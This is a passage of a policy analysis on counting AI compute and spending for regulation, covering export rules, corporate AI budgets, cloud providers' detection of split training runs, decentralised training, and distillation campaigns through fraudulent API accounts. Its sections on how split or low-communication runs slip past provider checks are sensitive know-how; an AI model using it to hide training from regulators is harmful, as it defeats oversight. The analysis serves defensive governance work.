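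Companies also object to the bureau's claim that section 744.23 has covered rented capacity since 2023. The bureau tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier data centres contestable. The 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" from the listed countries and did not expressly mention renting. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that companies from these countries could previously reach the chips through rented capacity elsewhere. An operator that relied on that understanding must now either report conduct it thought was legal or hope that the bureau does not pursue the matter. The dispute could also make operators reluctant to hand over old customer records, which investigators would need.

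Another complaint concerns the level of the limit, which WilmerHale calls notably low, at less than half the yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison is inexact because the allowance covered new chips each year and the new limit covers the capacity available at any time, but the new limit will affect more companies. Small customers will still be unaffected, since 758 H100s would cost about $33 million a year at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. Exceeding the limit also leads to a licence application, not an automatic refusal.

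A low limit also makes splitting harder. Under the present rule, a buyer would need 39 unlinked data centres to obtain 10^26 operations in 100 days without a licence. If the bureau had set the limit at 26.9 million TPP, 18 would have been enough, although the higher limit would have reduced the paperwork for data centres with a few Chinese customers.

Finally, a covered company can look for capacity that the rule does not count. WilmerHale notes that American companies get no exception for the data centres they operate abroad, so a covered company might be unable to rent 1,000 H100s from an American operator in Malaysia but able to rent them from the same operator in Virginia. American investigators can demand records directly from a site in Virginia. They have less power over foreign governments, and under the rule's preamble, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions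 and tighter controls on chips.

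## The case for buyers adding up their own AI spending

Only the buyer can collect the bills from every seller. A university or company whose teams buy AI separately usually has no reason to hide its total, so it can do much of the adding with ordinary accounting tools.

Buyers usually add up their AI spending because of cost, but the total can also matter for regulation. The developer in the European example exceeded 10^25 operations only because it had bought a trillion tokens from another company. If several teams had bought those tokens through their own accounts, the staff who prepare the notification could easily have missed some of the purchases.

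Suppose a firm spends $150,000 on AI in one month.

| Where the money goes | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI model services on the firm's main cloud | $30,000 |
| AI chips rented from the same cloud | $40,000 |
| First API account | $40,000 |
| Second API account | $20,000 |
| 300 individual subscriptions at $20 each | $6,000 |
| Other purchases on expense cards | $14,000 |

At the start, the finance department knows only that the month's cloud charges were large and that some of them were for AI.

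### One cloud bill, with labels

The firm's teams have a dozen cloud accounts between them. Consolidated billing lets the firm pay for all of them through one "management account" and download their combined cost and usage data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides this at no extra cost.

Combining accounts can also save money. AWS's *Effective billing date, account activity, and volume discounts* gives the example of two users who transfer 8 and 4 terabytes of data in a month. The rate falls after the first 10 terabytes, so together they pay $2,007.04, about $82 less than they would separately. Volume discounts therefore give buyers a reason to tell the seller which accounts belong together, even when a reporting threshold discourages them from doing so.

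Consolidated billing covers only accounts that have joined the group. If a researcher opens a cloud account with an expense card, that account's charges go on a separate bill. The combined bill also doesn't always show what a charge was for. In the example, the finance department can pick out the $30,000 of model services by name, but the $40,000 for rented chips is mixed with charges for chips that the firm rents for video work.

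Tags help with this. A tag is a label, such as a team or project name, that staff attach to a rented machine and that appears beside its cost in the billing data. The firm's teams have tagged the machines that account for $32,000 of the AI chip rental. The other $8,000 is also on the bill, but nothing there identifies it as AI.

### Limits that stop use and limits that only warn

Companies that sell model access through an API let customers set spending limits. Some limits stop requests, while others only send a message. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describe the following monthly controls. A "project" or "workspace" is a subdivision of a customer's account.

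| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Organisation or project | A notification goes out and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | Organisation or project | Requests fail, after a possible small overshoot |
| Anthropic tier cap | Organisation | Requests fail until the next month or until the customer gets a higher cap |
| Anthropic customer-set limit | Organisation or workspace | Requests fail until the customer raises the limit or the month ends |
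| Mistral spending limit | One workspace | The limit caps use, but there is none unless the customer sets it |

Customers can mistake an alert for a cap. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 against a cap of $1,000. Another replied that OpenAI had removed working hard limits about a year earlier, which the first customer disputed. These are users' accounts, and OpenAI's current documentation describes hard limits that stop requests. But a firm that relies on a limit should test what happens when spending reaches it.

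Budget alerts from cloud providers can be slower, since they depend on billing data that may arrive hours after the compute is used. If the data arrive eight hours late, a job on 750 H100s at $5 an hour each will have cost $30,000 by the time the alert goes out.

A limit on part of an account can also miss some of the use within it. Anthropic warns that a limit on a customer's default workspace may not count requests made through Anthropic's website console or some use of its coding tool. The limit on the whole organisation covers both.

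In the example, the firm sets a hard limit of $45,000 on its first API account and $25,000 on the second. Its spending stays within both limits, and the two accounts' usage pages together show the $60,000 it spent. But neither seller can enforce a limit on the combined total. To cap its total API spending at $60,000, the firm has to divide that sum between the sellers in advance, and one account may then reach its limit while the other has money left.

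These limits also don't apply to an account that a team opens on its own. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows $500 of API use a month, so twenty teams with separate accounts at that tier could spend a total of $10,000 a month without any team needing a higher cap.

### A single gateway for requests

A firm can get more detail by sending all its requests through a gateway, a server it runs that passes them on to the model provider. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes one for Claude models. By default, this gateway uses one credential for everyone's requests, so the provider's bill doesn't show which developer made each one. The gateway records that itself and can limit each developer's spending by day, week or month.

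The gateway compares the developer's spending so far with the limit before it forwards a request. It adds the cost of the request only after the response, so someone who has spent $499 of a $500 allowance can still make a request that costs $4, but the next request fails. Tracking spending this way is much faster than waiting for an invoice, but the gateway's figures are estimates, and Anthropic tells customers to check them against the provider's records. If the gateway can't identify a model's price, it charges a default rate so that no request counts as free.

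A monthly limit of $500 set for the whole organisation applies to each developer separately. With 300 developers, the firm could spend $150,000 a month without anyone exceeding the limit. To control its total, the firm would also need to set a limit with the provider on the organisation's combined spending.

By default, the gateway lets a request through if its database does not respond within two seconds. This keeps the service running but can make its count less accurate. A firm can choose to block requests instead, but then a database fault stops everyone's work. The gateway also deletes its spending totals after 13 months unless the firm changes the setting. That is long enough for an annual budget but too short for a rule that adds up purchases over twenty months, as in the example of the 200 jobs.

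That month, the gateway handles the firm's second API account and shows which developers spent the $20,000. It reveals no new spending, because the firm already had that total from the provider. The first account needs a different gateway, and requests from personal subscriptions don't pass through either one.

### A common format for bills

The firm now has a cloud bill in chip-hours and two API bills in tokens, each in its own layout. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) is a shared format for such bills. It comes from the FinOps Foundation, a Linux Foundation programme for people who manage technology costs.

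In FOCUS, every charge is a row in a table. The FinOps Foundation shows how a purchase of one million input tokens fits the existing columns, which separately record the quantity, unit, model, price and amount billed. Some software companies charge in their own credits, and the foundation's guidance provides columns for converting these into ordinary currency.

Finance staff can therefore add up the cost column without deciding how many tokens equal a chip-hour. The quantities stay in the table, so an engineer can later use them to estimate operations. FOCUS also has separate columns for the company that issued the invoice, the company that provides the service and the company whose infrastructure it runs on. A firm that buys one developer's model both directly and through a cloud provider can add the two amounts together, provided both sellers fill in the columns properly.

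The format depends on sellers adopting it. In January 2026, the FinOps Foundation's *Getting Started with FOCUS Datasets* named ten companies that supplied data in the format, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The firm in the example would have to convert at least some of its API bills itself.

FOCUS's support for tokens is also incomplete. Version 1.4, which the foundation's steering committee approved on 4 June 2026, added tools for matching charges to invoices. The Linux Foundation (2026) said native tracking of AI tokens would follow in version 1.5. In August it launched a separate Tokenomics Foundation, whose plans include adding token cost data to FOCUS.

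Shawn Alpay, the FinOps Foundation's director of data engineering, said in SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) that recording AI costs for each user, session and request produces so much data that handling it could become a noticeable part of the bill. He would consider letting customers choose how much detail they receive. A firm that wants only a monthly total doesn't need a row for every request, but it might need those rows to find out which team caused an increase.

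### What the firm finds by the end of the month

None of these tools finds the 300 subscriptions or the other card purchases, which together total $20,000. To find those, the finance department has to search card statements and expense claims for the names of AI companies. Suppose this search finds all the subscriptions and $11,000 of the other purchases. It misses the remaining $3,000 because that money went through an app store and a general software reseller, whose names don't suggest AI.

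| Tool | What it adds to the known total | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated cloud bill | $30,000 | Which of the rented chips ran AI |
| Tags | $32,000 | $8,000 of untagged chip rental |
| API usage pages and limits | $60,000 | Accounts that teams open themselves |
| Gateway | Nothing, but it names the users | Requests that go another way |
| FOCUS | Nothing, but it puts the bills in one table | Purchases for which there is no billing data |
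| Card and expense records | $17,000 | $3,000 bought through other merchants |

The firm has found $139,000 of its $150,000 in AI spending. Data from three sellers covered $122,000, and finding the other $17,000 took a search through hundreds of small payments. That search may not be worth the effort for a budget, but it matters more if the firm wants to know which outside services hold its data.

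The firm could also replace the individual subscriptions with a company plan, which would give it one bill instead of 300 claims. On some of Anthropic's plans, administrators can see each member's spending for the month and set a limit at which extra use pauses. However, staff could still pay for personal accounts themselves.

### Budgets that ran out early

Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first four months of 2026, according to Mint's *Uber's AI bill got so high*, which cites Bloomberg. If the company had budgeted evenly over the year, it was spending at three times the planned rate. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, so an employee who uses two can spend $3,000 a month. The limit came with a dashboard to track spending and a process for requesting more.

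Uber may not have been alone. In The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%*, J.R. Storment, executive director of the FinOps Foundation, recalls companies telling him in the spring of 2026 that they had already spent three times their token budget for the year. He doesn't say how many companies told him this, and his organisation exists to help with the problem.

In the Linux Foundation's *State of FinOps Survey* (2026), 98 per cent of 1,192 respondents were managing AI spending, up from 31 per cent two years earlier. The respondents work in cost management, so the figure is weak evidence about firms without such staff. It also doesn't measure how much of the spending they track. The survey is especially likely to miss purchases that employees make without approval, because cost managers can report only what they know about.

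In October 2026, the consulting firm Accenture began paying centrally for only the first $29 of each employee's monthly Claude use and charging the rest to a team or project budget, according to TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude*. Some employees had been spending as much as $1,000 a month, $971 of which would now move from the central budget to a team or project budget. The company told reporters that the $29 was not a hard limit, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*.

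Charging projects for their AI use makes managers consider whether it is worth the money. But it also spreads the spending over many budgets, so the company will know its total only if someone adds them up. Otherwise, a fall in the central AI budget could look like a saving when the spending has moved to project budgets.

### Delay, workarounds and savings

Central control of AI spending takes up staff time. Mint's *AI for everyone, but at what cost?*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple has cut the daily AI allowance for some engineering teams from $300 to $200, and that employees who need more must ask senior leaders for an exemption. An engineer who reaches the limit mid-task has to wait, use a weaker tool or find another way to pay.

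Heavy AI users at Accenture were trying to move to a more expensive type of account with a $250 weekly limit, according to TechRadar. The company would still see that spending. If employees turn to personal subscriptions instead, the company's recorded spending falls but its actual AI use does not, and its exposure to data leaks may not either.

Advertising agencies have tried gentler spending limits. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* describes how PMG, an American media agency, limits staff to $50 a day. Those who reach the limit more than once get a larger budget or advice on cheaper models. Another agency, Roast, found that its limit stopped some people from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software could do better. These are the agencies' own accounts, and neither includes figures for work lost or money saved.

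A lower limit saves money only on people who were spending more than the new limit. Some Apple employees told Bloomberg that few of their colleagues could use the full $300 daily allowance. Cutting it to $200 saves nothing on an engineer who spends $150 a day, and it delays the few who spend more. Before choosing a limit, a firm needs to know how its spending is distributed, and it can use the tools that enforce limits to find out without blocking anyone.

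*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Uber was spending less on AI even though its staff were using it more. The spending limits may have contributed, but firms can also save by sending simple requests to cheaper models. Present evidence supports adding up spending more strongly than it supports strict limits. Calculating a total takes little work once the main bills are in one place, while a hard limit can interrupt useful work and lead staff to do some of it where the firm can't see it.

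### Small purchases with public money

Public bodies have another reason to add up small purchases, because the rules for a purchase often depend on its size. US federal employees can use a government purchase card for small orders without seeking competing quotes. The ceiling for most of these orders, called the micro-purchase threshold, rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. Federal buying rules forbid officials from splitting a larger requirement just to stay below this threshold.

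An office that needs $24,000 of API credits for one project therefore can't split them into two purchases of $12,000. Two offices with unrelated projects can each spend $12,000, even with the same seller on the same day. This rule adds up what the government needs for one purpose, while the rule for cash deposits adds up what one person brings in during a day.

Auditors usually start by sorting card payments by cardholder, merchant and date, and looking for groups that together exceed the threshold. This would find the two payments of $12,000 if they were a few days apart. It could miss a subscription at $1,400 a month, or $16,800 a year. When auditors do find a group, they still have to establish whether the office knew from the start that it would need the whole amount.

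Buyers can only add up their AI spending if their paperwork is good, and it has often been poor. In a 2008 audit of federal purchase cards, GAO estimated that nearly 41 per cent of transactions lacked proper authorisation, confirmation by a second person that the goods had arrived, or both. The figure is old and doesn't measure how often purchases were split, but an auditor who can't tell who approved a purchase will also struggle to learn what it was for.

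Public spending data leave out many small AI purchases. Agencies generally don't have to report individual card purchases below the micro-purchase threshold to the federal contract database. If twenty offices each put $12,000 of AI services on a card, the government spends $240,000 and the database may have no record of it.

Central agreements can bring such purchases together. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, announced that those agencies could get OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for $1 each and Google's for 47 cents. An agency that signed up could cancel separate subscriptions and manage its users in one place. But an agency with 50 users pays the same flat $1 as one with 50,000, so measuring how much the government uses these systems requires the sellers' records of users and tokens.

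## Whether providers can recognise a split training run

A cloud provider would have to infer, mainly from its own records of chips, hours and network traffic, whether 200 jobs trained one model or 200 separate models. Seferis and Fist argue that this is probably possible. They reason from five assumptions about providers and customers, and did not test their method on real jobs.

### What the method assumes

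The assumptions are as follows:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model, because the equipment is so expensive.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, running time, network speed, data traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs, under coded customer identifiers, to one another or to a central regulator.
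- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and usually takes about 100 days.

Providers already collect most of these measurements, though only some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are. The main gap is a system for reporting them. Seferis and Fist think the obstacle is political because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure, but they think providers might start sharing voluntarily.

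Seferis and Fist aim to make a determined developer take at least three years to train a frontier model, since they accept that they can't prevent it entirely. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 47 in three and a half years, so competitors could match the slow developer's 10^26-operation model with about 2×10^24 operations. The slow developer's model would be no less dangerous in itself, but regulators would probably have dealt with similar models by then.

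### Sorting the jobs

The method has two steps, a sorting algorithm and a summing algorithm. The sorting algorithm labels each job "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider checks the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines (how fast they can exchange data) against a threshold for each. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. The provider ignores jobs that reach none.

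If a 10^26-operation run were split into 100 equal parts, each part would still meet the size threshold of 10^24 operations. Seferis and Fist would base the bandwidth threshold on the fastest connectors available for AI chips.

Each of the 200 jobs in the earlier example is too small to qualify by size, and its speed of about 2.5×10^17 operations a second is also below the limit that Seferis and Fist's reasoning implies. The provider would therefore keep each job only because of its bandwidth. Training one model on 750 chips normally requires a very fast network, so each job would probably qualify, but a provider that set the bandwidth threshold too high would discard all 200 before adding them up.

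### Adding them up

The summing algorithm starts with one customer's remaining jobs. For every possible period, it adds up jobs that ran one after another, then jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combinations of both. The provider flags the customer for inspection if any of these sums reaches the legal total or exceeds a limit on operations per second.

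Spreading 10^26 operations over three and a half years, the middle of the range that Seferis and Fist propose, gives a limit of about 9×10^17 operations a second. About 900 H100s reach that limit at their theoretical peak, or about 2,300 at 40 per cent of peak. Seferis and Fist don't settle which count a provider should use.

The customer in the example runs ten jobs at once, which together perform 2.5×10^18 operations a second, nearly three times the limit. If the jobs exchange data as parts of one training run, the provider flags the customer in the first month. If they train separate models, they have no reason to exchange data, so the provider does not add simultaneous jobs together. It can still add up one job from each month, but over twenty months that comes to only 10^25 operations, which is below both limits. The method gives the right answer in both cases, as long as the customer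 has a single account.

A provider can look for a split training run without checking every possible combination of jobs, which would take about 10^60 sums for 200 jobs. Standard scheduling methods can find the largest chain of jobs that don't overlap in time, and the provider only needs to combine simultaneous jobs that exchange data.

The rate check has no minimum duration, so a customer who rented 3,000 H100s for an hour would exceed the limit after performing about 0.004 per cent of 10^26 operations. An easy fix would be to require at least 10^24 operations as well. A customer running exactly at the limit would reach that total in 13 days, so the delay in detection would matter little.

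### Three claims of effectiveness

Seferis and Fist claim that the sorting works because a developer can disguise training only by adding other work, which doesn't reduce the operations, speed and bandwidth the training needs. This is persuasive for operations, because the provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It is weaker for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less of it. The argument also covers only whether the provider would miss training runs. A provider that flagged every job would miss none, so the argument is little help in judging how useful the sorting would be.

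The next claim, that the method catches jobs run in sequence, is the strongest of the three. Cutting a run into stages doesn't change how fast it uses compute, so the provider can apply the rate limit without knowing whether one job continued training a model from an earlier one. But the method will also flag a customer who runs a series of large, unrelated jobs.

The last claim is that the method catches jobs run in parallel, unless they can train almost independently. Copies of a model that train together normally exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. Seferis and Fist knew of experiments that cut this traffic by a factor of 500, but argued that even after a thousandfold cut, the traffic from a frontier model would still be visible. They also expected the exchanges to come at regular intervals, and thought it suspicious for a training job to exchange any data with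 the outside world.

Seferis and Fist name one exception, which involves a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts, only some of which work on each token. If developers could train the parts separately and join them at the end, the jobs would need to exchange almost nothing. Researchers have done this with small models, but Seferis and Fist knew of no such result with frontier models.

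### Missing links and missing data

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. Google has released records from its clusters, and other researchers have used a supercomputer's records for a contest in classifying jobs. Researchers can't use either dataset to measure how often the method would miss a split training run or flag an innocent customer.

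The summing algorithm also starts from one customer's identity, so someone must already have linked that customer's accounts. If the 200 jobs are spread over four unlinked accounts, each account runs two or three at a time. Three jobs perform about 7.6×10^17 operations a second, which is below the limit, so the provider flags none of the accounts. Counting chips at peak speed would help, because even two jobs would then exceed the limit if they exchanged data with each other. Traffic between accounts could also be evidence that they belong to the same customer, but the published algorithm groups jobs by customer before it examines their traffic.

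The assumption of fewer than ten capable providers is also less secure than it was. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, so the world's chips could in principle have supported about 400 such runs at once. This total doesn't show how many providers own a large enough cluster, but more providers will be able to host a 10^26 run as they add chips, even if only a few can host the very largest runs. A provider that hosts a tenth of the 90-day run needs only about 3,800 H100s.

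Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers is unimportant. This is true if every provider reports to a central regulator, since each additional provider adds only one set of reports. The number matters more if every pair of providers has to compare customers, because ten providers form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

### How many false alarms?

Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs, and assume the burden will be tolerable because so few companies can afford frontier training. But the rate limit is far below the speed of a typical frontier run, so it would affect many other companies.

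The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of the world's chips to calculate roughly how many customers would have more than 2,300 H100s at once. The result depends on what share of the world's chips these customers rent and how many each has, both of which are guesses.

| Share of the world's chips | Average of 5,000 chips per customer | Average of 20,000 chips per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 310 customers | 80 customers |
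| 30 per cent | 940 customers | 240 customers |

If a dozen of these customers were training frontier models, between 85 and 99 per cent of the alarms would be false. The real number could be lower, because the provider doesn't combine simultaneous jobs that exchange no data. It could also be higher, because the stock of chips has grown since 2025.

Even 940 inspections would be possible. At two weeks' work each, they would take about 40 person-years, slightly more than the European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could do in a year. Most could probably be shorter, since a customer could show that its chips are running a finished model or training several small ones. The burden would be small compared with the millions of suspicious activity reports that banks send the US government each year, though it would fall on far fewer firms.

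The burden would grow as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the rate limit must fall equally fast to stay as strict. After two years it would be about 100 H100s at peak speed, or 250 at 40 per cent of peak. Seferis and Fist point out that only the numbers in their method would have to change. No rate limit would help with a customer who removes the safeguards from a published model, which they note can be cheap.

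### Training with little communication

The July 2025 paper *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan, gives less reason for optimism that providers can recognise parallel jobs as parts of one training run. It distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. Both have become easier because copies of a model can now be trained with much less communication between them.

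In the conventional method, each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and all the sites combine their changes after every batch. The paper gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds and synchronising over the internet takes 60, so the chips work only about 6 per cent of the time. If the sites synchronise once every 500 batches instead, the chips work about 97 per cent of the time.

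A Google DeepMind method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes such long gaps workable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the mathematics. Each of M sites begins with the same weights, θ, and trains alone for a fixed number of steps until it has its own weights, θₘ. The sites then compute their average change:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

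A second optimiser, or procedure for adjusting a model's weights, uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the sites begin again. The simplest update would average the sites' weights. DiLoCo produced much better models by also carrying part of each previous update forward, a technique called momentum.

### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run by volunteers over ordinary internet connections and calls it the largest of its kind. A few months later, *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reported a smaller run, Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The table compares these with two earlier runs, estimating training compute at six operations per weight per token.

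| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 0.06% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 0.03% |

Covenant-72B therefore took about as much compute as one of the 200 jobs in the example. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 per cent, despite being trained on nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was well behind the frontier by 2026.

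0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record, citing a model with 107 billion weights from July 2025. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a model of that size over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. But the company compares the models by number of weights, and a larger model can take less compute to train if it trains on fewer tokens.

Reports of these runs measure efficiency in different ways. In the Covenant run, groups of at least eight chips trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds synchronising, so they were training 94.5 per cent of the time. That figure accounts for time spent waiting but not for how much the model learned from each operation. Avraham and colleagues compare tokens processed per unit of computing power and report that Pluralis-8B was 63 per cent as efficient as a central cluster of H100s.

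Epoch AI uses earlier DiLoCo experiments to estimate how much splitting a run across sites reduces learning. Moving from one site to eight was about equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. A developer who split a run over eight sites might therefore need 1.5×10^26 operations to match a central run of 10^26. At the prices Heim and Egan used in 2023, that would raise the cost from $350 million to about $525 million, and providers would have more compute to notice.

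Google's results suggest a smaller loss. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Gemma 4 models, the new method averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for the conventional one. However, the physical experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and the results for more than a million chips come from simulations.

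### How far from the frontier?

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2025. These runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI still thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

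Split training runs are closer to legal thresholds than to the frontier. A run would need 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 210 times as much to reach 10^26. If compute grew 20-fold a year, runs would reach the first threshold in about one year and the second in just under two. That growth rate is probably too high, since Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller.

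Folding@home, a volunteer project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 operations a second at its peak. An AI project with that much usable computing power could perform about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to pass the European threshold but not 10^26. Epoch AI also considers a network with about $30 billion invested in it, as much as Bitcoin's, which could perform 3×10^27 operations.

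If volunteers did train a model that large on their own machines, cloud providers would have few records of it. The contributors to Pluralis-8B used mostly consumer hardware, joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, and each held only one part of the model.

### What this means for the method

A more immediate worry for providers is a customer who rents several large sites. The rate limit can still catch a run split this way, because each part may be fast enough to exceed the limit. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days performs about 1.2×10^19 operations a second. Even if the customer divides it into 12 equal parts, each part exceeds the limit of 9×10^17, so the provider can flag it without linking accounts or detecting an exchange of data. If the run takes 18 months, each part exceeds the limit only if the customer divides it into no more than two equal parts. If there are more equal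 parts than this, the provider has to link them.

The traffic between sites is now weaker evidence than Seferis and Fist expected. The Covenant run compressed its updates more than 146-fold and sent them once every 30 steps. Together, these cut traffic more than 4,000-fold compared with sending full updates after every step, well beyond the thousandfold cut Seferis and Fist considered. At those settings, each participant uploads about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes. A provider can't judge whether that is unusual without knowing how much data its other customers send.

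Exchanging data with another site is no longer suspicious in itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 in multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, although developers will probably build bigger single sites first. A company that uses only its own data centres can add up the run from its own records, but as multi-site training becomes more common, a growing number of honest customers will produce the same traffic as customers hiding a run.

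Split training runs may also become harder to recognise by their regular timing. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised about every 38 minutes, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that developers could probably mask such patterns. Google's newer method already makes exchanges less regular for engineering reasons. Its sites work at different speeds and send parts of the model in the background, so that a failure at one site doesn't stop the others.

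Reinforcement learning also makes a split training run hard to recognise. In this stage, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which resembles the ordinary running of a finished model. The machines generating them need to send back only text and scores, not updates to the weights. In INTELLECT-2, a run that coordinated more than 800 machines, these machines used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but a data threshold based on the size of the model could easily miss it.

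The method looks sound for jobs run in sequence and for fast runs split into a few large parts, provided the records are complete. It is much less certain for slower runs, for many small parts and for reinforcement learning. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reaches the compatible conclusion that detecting parallel jobs from the amount of data they exchange and the addresses they contact may be possible, but will probably be hard unless providers share information.

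### Asking the chips

Seferis and Fist suggest that hardware-based verification may become necessary if parallel jobs can train a model with almost no communication between them. The chip would produce a signed record of the code, data or settings it had used, which an inspector could check without seeing the code, data or settings themselves. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the technology already existed, and estimated that building it into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

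Such a record could be much better evidence than network traffic. If it contained a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of each job, an inspector could tell that one job had continued another, even under a different account or at a different provider. Parallel jobs that load the same updated weights after each exchange would also have matching fingerprints. If parts of a model were trained separately, their fingerprints would not match those of any other job until a final job joined the parts, so the inspector might not discover the split until then.

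The record would help only if providers required it and inspectors could trust the hardware. Older chips might not be able to produce one, and they will remain in use for years. Google's experiments show that a single training run can use chips from different generations, so a check that covered only new hardware could miss part of the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes work on such mechanisms as preliminary.

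### A trial that could settle it

Providers could test most of the method on records they already have. Several would pool a year of job records, using shared codes to identify customers. The records would include some training runs that developers had agreed to identify. Researchers would split the records of those runs into smaller jobs, assign the jobs to different customers and providers, and mix them with the rest. Analysts who didn't know which jobs belonged together would then apply the method.

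The trial would need hundreds of these artificial splits. If it used only 30 and the analysts found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they found all of 300, the upper limit would be about 1 per cent. Researchers should also repeat the test with some account links removed and with one provider's records left out, since real records will have such gaps. The number of other customers flagged in the trial would replace the guesses in the table of false alarms.

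Researchers would also have to run some low-communication training, because old records can't show what it looks like to a provider. Renting 1,000 H100s from each of two providers for a week would cost about $1.7 million at $5 per chip-hour. The providers could then compare the traffic with that of ordinary customers of a similar size. If the two overlapped heavily, no data threshold would separate them, and providers would have to rely on the rate limit, account linking and, eventually, the chips' own records.

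## Whether many accounts can be traced to one buyer

To add up a split purchase, a seller first has to work out which accounts belong to the same buyer. The most detailed public evidence on how well sellers can do this comes from AI developers that sell API access to their models. In 2026, several of them accused other companies of distilling their models on a large scale. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attempt that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

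These buyers were avoiding bans and usage limits, not a compute threshold. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, and its terms of service forbid this kind of copying. But a developer looking for these buyers faces the same problem as a cloud provider looking for a split training run, because no single account shows the buyer's total usage.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most figures. They are its own account and rest largely on records that only it holds. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China.

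Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

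The September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, including almost 300,000 requests relayed through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period.

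| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
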